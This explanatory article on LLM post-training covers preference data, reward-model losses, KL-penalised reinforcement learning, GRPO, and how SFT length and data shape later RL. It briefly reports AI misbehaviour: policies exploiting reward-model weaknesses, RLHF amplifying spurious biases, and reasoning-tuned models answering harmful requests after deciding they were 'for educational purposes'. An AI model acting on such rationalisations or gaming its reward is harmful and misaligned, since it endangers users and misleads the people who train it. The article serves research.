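The age and strength of the models that wrote the answers seem to matter too. The researchers took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, generated new answers and labels with their own pipeline, and got better results than with the original datasets. Their final mixture also beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers come from models weaker than it.

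The choice of judge mattered much less. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, labels from GPT-4o led to an average score of 57.3, while labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B led to 57.2. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B led to the lowest score among the five judges, 56.6. A developer would lose little by using an open-weight judge instead of a closed one.

### Why Meta kept collecting comparisons

A reward model is trained on answers from one version of the policy and then scores answers from the next. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. Before each round of tuning for *Llama 2*, Meta therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions of the chat model. The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta hired more annotators and they became faster.

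In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that a fixed set of comparisons is not enough because it covers only a small part of the possible prompts and answers, and RLHF can move the policy a long way from where it started. They cite an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which the trained policy's probability for an answer was on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the initial model's. Making each token about 13% more likely is enough to produce a ratio this large in a 200-token answer, because the changes multiply across tokens.

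Dong and colleagues' own recipe repeats a short loop. The current policies write two answers to each prompt in a batch, a judge labels the pairs, and the developer adds them to all the earlier data and updates the policies. Dong and colleagues could not afford human annotators, so they used a model trained on public preference data as the judge. This judge stays the same while the policy changes, so it could run into the problem Meta described. They conjecture that it works anyway because a model that judges answers usually generalises better than one that writes them.

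New comparisons kept Meta's reward models up to date, but they became harder to make as the chat model improved. Annotators rated more pairs "negligibly better" or unsure and fewer "significantly better". Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they rated significantly better but on only 54.7% of those they rated negligibly better, where guessing would give 50%. Meta also asked its annotators to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. In later rounds it paired answers from the new model with answers from the previous one, which made the answers more varied and let Meta check, without extra work, whether the new model was better.

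Meta's batches grew so much that the last four contain 55% of its comparisons. The first SFT model could have written only a small part of the compared answers, and it influenced the later batches only indirectly. For InstructGPT, by contrast, most of the compared answers came from instruction-tuned models, and only some came from models trained with RLHF. So the first route is probably stronger for a developer who collects preferences once than for one who keeps collecting them.

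### The pairwise loss

A reward model gives each answer a score, but annotators only say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI, Meta and many others connect the two with a pairwise loss. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, it is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the difference between two scores determines how likely one side is to win.

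Suppose the reward model gives the preferred explanation of the blue sky a score of 2 and the vague one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first answer is about 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

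Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the plain loss ignores this. Meta therefore subtracted a margin m, which depends on the rating:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

With scores of 2 and 1 and a margin of 1, the number inside the brackets is 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss rises to about 0.69. The gradient that pushes the scores apart also nearly doubles in size, from 0.27 to 0.5. The scores would have to differ by 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31.

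Meta tried a small and a large set of margins for its helpfulness reward model. A margin of 1 means "significantly better" in the small set and only "slightly better" in the large one. The table gives both sets and the share of test pairs on which each version agreed with the annotators:

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
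|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most where the answers clearly differed, but the average gain was only about half a point. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta warned that this could be a problem because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to how the scores are distributed.

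When annotators rank several answers to one prompt, the resulting pairs share answers. Nine answers, for example, make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into one dataset, its reward model overfitted in a single pass, so OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch. This also took less computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

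The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that its contractors' example answers averaged zero. The instruction data thus set the zero point of the InstructGPT reward, although a uniform shift can't change which answer scores higher.

The loss also contains no information about why an annotator preferred an answer. If the better answers in the data tend to share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that RLHF can amplify a bias that appears alongside better answers, even when the annotators have no preference for the bias itself.

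### Mixing public and in-house comparisons

Meta left millions of third-party examples out of SFT but kept public data for its reward models. Its annotators made 1.4 million of the roughly 2.9 million comparisons used for *Llama 2*. The other 1.5 million came from public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and more than two thirds of these came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta's own conversations averaged 3.9 turns, while most of the public datasets had one turn per example.

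Meta first used the public comparisons to get its reward models started while it was still collecting its own. It kept the public data afterwards, even though other models had written those answers and the reward model only had to judge answers from Llama 2-Chat. Meta saw no negative transfer, meaning that the public data did not make the reward models worse at their task. It hoped the variety would help the reward models generalise and leave fewer weaknesses for the policy to exploit.

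The company trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may be helpful and unsafe, and a refusal may be safe and unhelpful. After trying many mixtures, Meta settled on these:

- The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, together with equal parts sampled from its safety comparisons and from the public datasets.
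- The safety reward model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which made up 90% of the mixture. The other 10% was helpfulness data, both Meta's own and public.

The 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful when both answers in a pair were safe. Safety does little to distinguish such answers, so the reward model has to score them on usefulness too.

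Meta also added a loss term that trained the safety reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe answers it identified from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy at choosing between two answers rose by less than one percentage point.

The table shows how often several reward models agreed with annotators on three sets of comparisons. The Open Assistant model is a public reward model. For GPT-4, Meta asked the model which answer was better.

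| Judge | Meta's helpfulness test | Meta's safety test | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | – |
| Open Assistant reward model | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each scored highest on their own subject, although the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on safety. The Open Assistant model did reasonably well on Anthropic's data but scored 14 points lower on Meta's test of answers from Llama 2-Chat, little better than chance. Part of this drop must reflect harder test pairs, since Meta's helpfulness model also scored nine points lower on Meta's test than on Anthropic's. The Open Assistant model's larger drop fits the idea that a reward model works best on answers like those in its training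 data. But it was also a much smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The evidence for "no negative transfer" is thin. Meta did not publish the scores of reward models trained with and without the public comparisons, so readers can't tell whether the public data helped or just did no harm. Meta also trained a more general reward model on public datasets to check that improvements in its own reward scores were real, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging.

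In-house preference data can compare answers from the model being trained, which a public dataset collected before that model existed can't do. In-house SFT data lacks this advantage because a good written answer can be equally useful to many models. A developer can get much of the advantage from public prompts by generating new answers and having another model judge them, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3.

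Dong and colleagues provide a rough comparison of public preference mixtures. A reward model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained on four public datasets scored 55.0 for safety and 62.4 for reasoning on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. One based on the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on a larger public collection scored 87.8 and 86.4. The starting model changed along with the data, so the gain can't be credited to the larger collection alone. Before any reward-model training, the same Llama 3 model scored 71.3 and 73.5 when prompted to judge the answers, higher than the Llama 2 reward model on both measures.

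### Where the reward model starts

A reward model can't score answers without language ability, so developers build it from an existing model. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model.

Meta's reason was that both models should have the same knowledge. Suppose the reward model has learned when an obscure bridge opened and the chat model hasn't. The reward model will give high scores to answers with the right year, and training on those scores may lead the chat model to state years it hasn't learned. In the opposite case, the chat model has learned the year, but the reward model can't distinguish it from a wrong year stated confidently. Meta argued that such a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. The argument is plausible, but Meta published no experiment with a different starting point for the reward model.

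OpenAI's experience suggests that the starting point need not match so closely. The final InstructGPT reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on nine public language datasets, for tasks such as reading comprehension and multiple-choice science questions. This differs from OpenAI's general description of InstructGPT, in which the reward model starts from the instruction-tuned (SFT) model. OpenAI used the tuned GPT-3 mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

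The same 6-billion-parameter reward model also scored answers from the 175-billion-parameter policy, which must have contained much knowledge that the reward model lacked. OpenAI had tried larger reward models, but their training was less stable, and in early experiments the smaller ones led to equally strong policies. These results are evidence against the SFT mixture having a large effect on a reward model's overall quality through its starting weights. They are less informative about particular habits or values, because two reward models can be equally accurate overall and still score certain kinds of answer differently.

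Starting from an existing chat model can also make a reward model depend on another company's private data. Dong and colleagues aimed to show what developers could achieve with fully open datasets, but their reward model started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, the only version available to them early in the project. That model's weights are public, but outsiders can't inspect the data Meta used to tune it. A list of the public comparisons used to train the reward model would therefore omit some of the data that shaped it.

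### Value biases that survive preference training

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions were about the best thing and half about the worst.

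To turn the scores into a measure of values, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The researchers describe the effect as medium-sized.

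On average, both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The developers of these ten reward models used different training data and methods, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons in the same order and identical settings. In one experiment they used about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection and saved the reward models every 1,000 steps. The gap in values was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, but it stopped narrowing about a third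 of the way through training and never closed.

They then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second public collection. The source of the data made little difference, but mitigating the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models required roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

That figure does not hold for every reward model. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from another research group still differed markedly after more than 630,000. That group had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might reduce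 a bias faster.

These experiments show that a reward model's starting point can affect its judgements even when the preference data is identical, so the second route is real. However, they vary the underlying model rather than the SFT mixture, and Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining data and design as well as in instruction tuning. The researchers also found the same difference between agency and communion in the word probabilities of the two base models, before any instruction tuning. SFT evidently neither created nor removed this bias.

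To check one of their measures, the researchers also used SFT to make a Gemma model favour ten words associated with authority, then tested whether the measure could find those words by comparing the tuned model with the original. The measure identified them better than the alternatives they tried. A small amount of SFT can therefore shift the preferences in a model's word probabilities, where the Llama and Gemma biases also appeared. But the researchers didn't build a reward model from the altered Gemma, so it is unknown whether the shift would have survived preference training.

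A direct test would tune one base model on two different SFT mixtures, start a reward model from each and train both on the same comparisons. Christian and colleagues describe the interaction between pretraining biases and later-stage data as underexplored. SFT usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so reward model training may remove its effects more easily. If so, the choice of SFT mixture would matter little to developers with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, while those with only a few thousand would have more reason to check which mixture their reward model started from.

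## What instruction tuning leaves for reinforcement learning to do

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers, which at first come from the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning therefore largely determines which behaviours the first rewards can reinforce. If the developer uses a KL penalty, it also limits how far the policy can move from the tuned model.

### Answers the policy never writes

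Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a checker accepts two of eight answers, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If it accepts or rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

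Such prompts can make up a large part of a dataset. When Amazon's team prepared questions for the web-search stage of *Rufus-Air*, the policy failed all eight attempts on 15.5% of them and succeeded every time on 31.4%. The team kept only questions that the policy had answered correctly in one to three of the eight attempts.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether SFT can supply the missing successes. The task has two operations on a five-digit string: one rotates the string by a place, and the other adds three to its first digit. Qu used SFT to teach three small models each operation separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All the copies then had the same reinforcement learning on combined problems, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. The table shows the share of correct answers on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement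 learning:

| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Without combined examples, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a combined test problem, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. Gemma improved because it had a few successes to build on, and Qu found that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. The task is artificial, but the results show that a few hundred SFT examples can determine whether reinforcement learning works.

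### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty adds a second limit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe most post-training as a search for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The second term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the penalty β · log(π/π_SFT) from the classic sequence. This problem has an exact solution:

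π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

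Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the better one scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The better answer's odds then grow by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the tuned model gave that answer a probability of 10%, its odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a probability of about 45%. If its probability started at 0.1%, it rises only to about 0.7%. To reach 50% from 0.1%, the better answer would have to score about 3.5 points higher than the other answer.

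In this example, a developer who added enough SFT examples to raise the starting probability from 0.1% to 10% would achieve more than the reinforcement learning does. SFT is well suited to this because the policy doesn't have to generate the answer first. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient equals that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y|x) for the example answer and zero for all others. An answer with a probability of 0.1% gets a reward of 1,000, which exactly offsets how rarely the policy generates it.

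The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training usually stops well short of it. Rare answers are also hard to find by sampling. If the model samples 16 answers to a prompt, an answer with a 10% probability appears at least once 81% of the time, and one with a 0.1% probability appears less than 2% of the time.

Many developers now use a very weak penalty or none. Amazon's team set β to zero for Rufus-Air's reasoning stage and most of its coding stage. In the search stage, where a model judged the answers, the team set β to 0.001 and measured drift from the start of that stage, not from the SFT checkpoint. Even this weak penalty seemed to restrain the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens. Entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 with the penalty and to 1.12 without it. When β is near zero, the formula places almost no limit on the policy, and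 the main constraint is which answers the policy happens to write.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

Developers often choose SFT data by testing the model after SFT, assuming that a higher score at that stage leads to a better model after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on written reasoning and then with GRPO on maths problems. Two kinds of data raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks after SFT without a matching gain after GRPO.

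A model trained on the same examples for eight epochs scored higher after SFT than one trained for two, but was visibly worse after reinforcement learning. For Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising for four epochs, while the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but more SFT led to worse results after reinforcement learning.

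With the same SFT budget, training on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than training on a random sample, but often led to a worse final model. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but teach it less about long reasoning.

Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

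Kang and colleagues then looked for better ways to predict the final result. One was the loss on held-out examples, which eventually rose sharply in over-trained models even as their test scores improved. The other was pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, its estimated pass@k on that problem is

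pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 1 answer in 256 is correct, pass@1 is 0.4% but pass@64 is 25%. Pass@64 therefore gives credit for rare successes, which reinforcement learning can make more common.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking after reinforcement learning (1 would be a perfect match):

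| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Ordinary SFT scores were still informative, but a developer relying on them could easily pick the wrong checkpoint. Developers can't use held-out loss to compare models tuned on different datasets, because it also depends on how closely the held-out text resembles each dataset. They can use Pass@64 for this. It requires at least 64 answers to every problem, but generating them takes little compute compared with the reinforcement learning runs, which took up to five days each.

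These results cover only mathematics with checkable answers. The Llama and Mistral models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the best number of epochs for a base model may differ.

### Training the first stage for too long

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, examined what happens inside an over-trained model. They tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths data and compared the checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs:

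| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra problems solved with several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |

The longer training barely changed the score but removed most of the variety. If each token were a choice between two candidates, an entropy of 0.184 would mean that the more likely one had a probability of about 95.5%, and 0.024 would mean about 99.6%. Over 200 tokens, the model with less training would write its most likely answer about once in 10,000 attempts, while the one with more would do so nearly half the time. GRPO learns by comparing the answers in a group, so it can't learn from a group in which they are all the same.

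Reinforcement learning then improved the 32-epoch model much less, on maths and on other tasks. The model's gradients were larger, but its weights changed less. Liu and colleagues restored much of the improvement from reinforcement learning by averaging the over-trained weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for the overconfident predictions.

Starting reinforcement learning from an earlier SFT checkpoint also worked better in other experiments with automatically computed rewards. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, reports noticeably worse final accuracy when reinforcement learning started from the last SFT checkpoint instead of an earlier one. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, starting from models with one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model began with a lower reward but ended with the highest.

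One epoch is not a general rule, though. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter model to run code while it reasoned, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints saved after epochs 1, 8 and 16. Only the run from epoch 8 remained stable. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but used it badly, and reinforcement learning amplified this misuse. The epoch-16 model had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 model before reinforcement learning, but training from it collapsed too. The researchers recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and answer length instead of training loss.

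Longer supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often helps when no reinforcement learning follows. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which several epochs were important for learning to reason, and others in which early checkpoints gave reinforcement learning a better start. Both findings can be true, because the final SFT score doesn't measure how much the model can still improve.

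There is much less evidence about learned reward models, and the closest comes from DPO and similar methods. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate and left the preference training unchanged. The SFT models improved moderately, but the results after preference training improved more. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, the gains were about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Mistral. A lower learning rate makes SFT gentler, so these gains are consistent with the maths results, but the experiment didn't test training length. Skipping SFT seems unwise, because *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) found that DPO worked poorly when it started from a base model.

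Over-training might cause a different problem with a learned reward model. A checker gives identical rewards to answers that are all right or all wrong, but a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. GRPO can then still compute nonzero advantages for a group of nearly identical answers, though the differences may be mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Amazon's team calculated that when one answer in a group of 16 beats 15 tied answers, its advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by 1 point or by 0.1. They removed the division from the search stage because the judge used there was noisy. An overconfident SFT model might therefore learn from random differences where a checker would have provided no training signal. Testing this would require varying the length of SFT before RLHF.

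### What Rufus-Air's later stages changed

*Rufus-Air* offers an unusually detailed record of what happens after SFT. Amazon's team started reinforcement learning from step 3,799 of 7,112, partway through the second of three epochs, because test scores had already levelled off. Seven more stages followed. The table gives the main results for each, measured just before and just after it:

| Stage | Test | Before | After |
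|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench (checkable instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Instruction following | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
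| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The largest gains were in long conversations and creative writing. Competition maths, already strong after SFT, didn't improve, and the AIME score fell by less than one problem's worth. Some of the other changes are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint gave GPQA scores of 71.1 and 73.4, and the gain on SWE-bench had disappeared by the end of the pipeline.

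The coding stage fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly makes occasional successes more reliable. Pass@1 rose by 7.3 points, but pass@8 rose by only 2.3, from 85.1 to 87.4. Part of the difference is that pass@8 had less room to rise, but the policy could already solve most of these problems within eight attempts before the stage began.

In the RLHF stage, the policy answered about 76,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, and an open reward model scored the answers, with a penalty for length. The earlier stages had no checker for creative writing, so it is a natural place for a learned reward to help. The other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. In trial runs, however, unfiltered prompts from the same dataset damaged coding and instruction following, and prompts from another dataset were too complex for the reward model to score consistently.

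We can't tell from the record how much reinforcement learning added to SFT overall, because the SFT checkpoint has scores for only five of the 16 benchmarks that the team followed through the pipeline: GPQA, two years of AIME, IFEval and IFBench. The team first measured programming after the reasoning stage, long conversations after the coding stage, and creative writing just before RLHF. The creative writing score of 38.6% may have been lower than it would have been right after SFT. If so, RLHF was partly repairing damage from the stages in between. The team did notice that answers had grown longer during SFT and the stages with checkable rewards without becoming correspondingly more useful.

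The available scores show that a stage can help with skills it doesn't target. The IFBench score rose from 57.8 after SFT to 63.8 before the instruction-following stage began. That stage also produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint. Amazon's team suggests that a model has to reason about complex instructions before it can follow them.

### Does SFT only memorise?

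In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarized their experiments as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If they are right, SFT can teach a model to handle problems like its examples, but only reinforcement learning can teach it to handle different ones.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found strong support for part of this. They invented thousands of biographies and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that combined a fact it had learned in training with one given in the prompt, such as what the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor does for a living. After SFT on about 181,000 such questions, the model answered 90% of questions correctly when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a relation that the training questions had never used.

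Another copy had SFT separately on the two component skills, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt. It scored only 35% on the familiar chains and 24% on those with new relations. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then greatly improved this copy, including on new relations, but barely improved the copy tuned directly on combined questions. In this experiment, reinforcement learning generalised only after SFT had taught the component skills.

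Other experiments suggest that SFT can generalise too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one epoch, Qwen3 14B had improved at maths but gained little in programming and science, and had got worse at following instructions. Many earlier studies stopped at about this point. After eight epochs, it had improved in all four areas. Its programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%.

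The results also depended on the data and the model. Training Qwen3 14B on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved its scores in science and programming, while training it on a large public set of lower-quality maths solutions lowered both. Weaker models copied the length of the reasoning without gaining much from it. The training also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes".

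The study has no matching reinforcement learning run, so it can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning generalises better. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same maths problems with each method, then tested it on maths and 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well in maths but worse on the other tasks.

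That comparison gave SFT much less data, because reinforcement learning used eight answers to each problem. The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT set:

- With about 39,000 answers, matching the number of correct ones in the reinforcement learning run, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks.
- With about 138,000, matching the total and including some 98,000 wrong answers, it did about equally well. The researchers suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful steps.

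Answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3 14B, and a mixture worked better than either. In the full-sized set, the best mixture had 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, and training on it beat reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale to rare solution methods. Larger sets contained more of them, and models trained on those sets used them more often on the other tasks.

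Part of the original gap may be due to answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, guessing should score about 10%, but the model tuned on Qwen3 14B's answers scored 1.1%, probably because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and this test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

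These experiments are good evidence that imitation can do more than memorise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had also traced many of SFT's reported failures to narrow data rather than to its loss. But the result from Hou and colleagues doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because most of the answers in their best mixture came from a model already trained with it. A developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to collect those answers.
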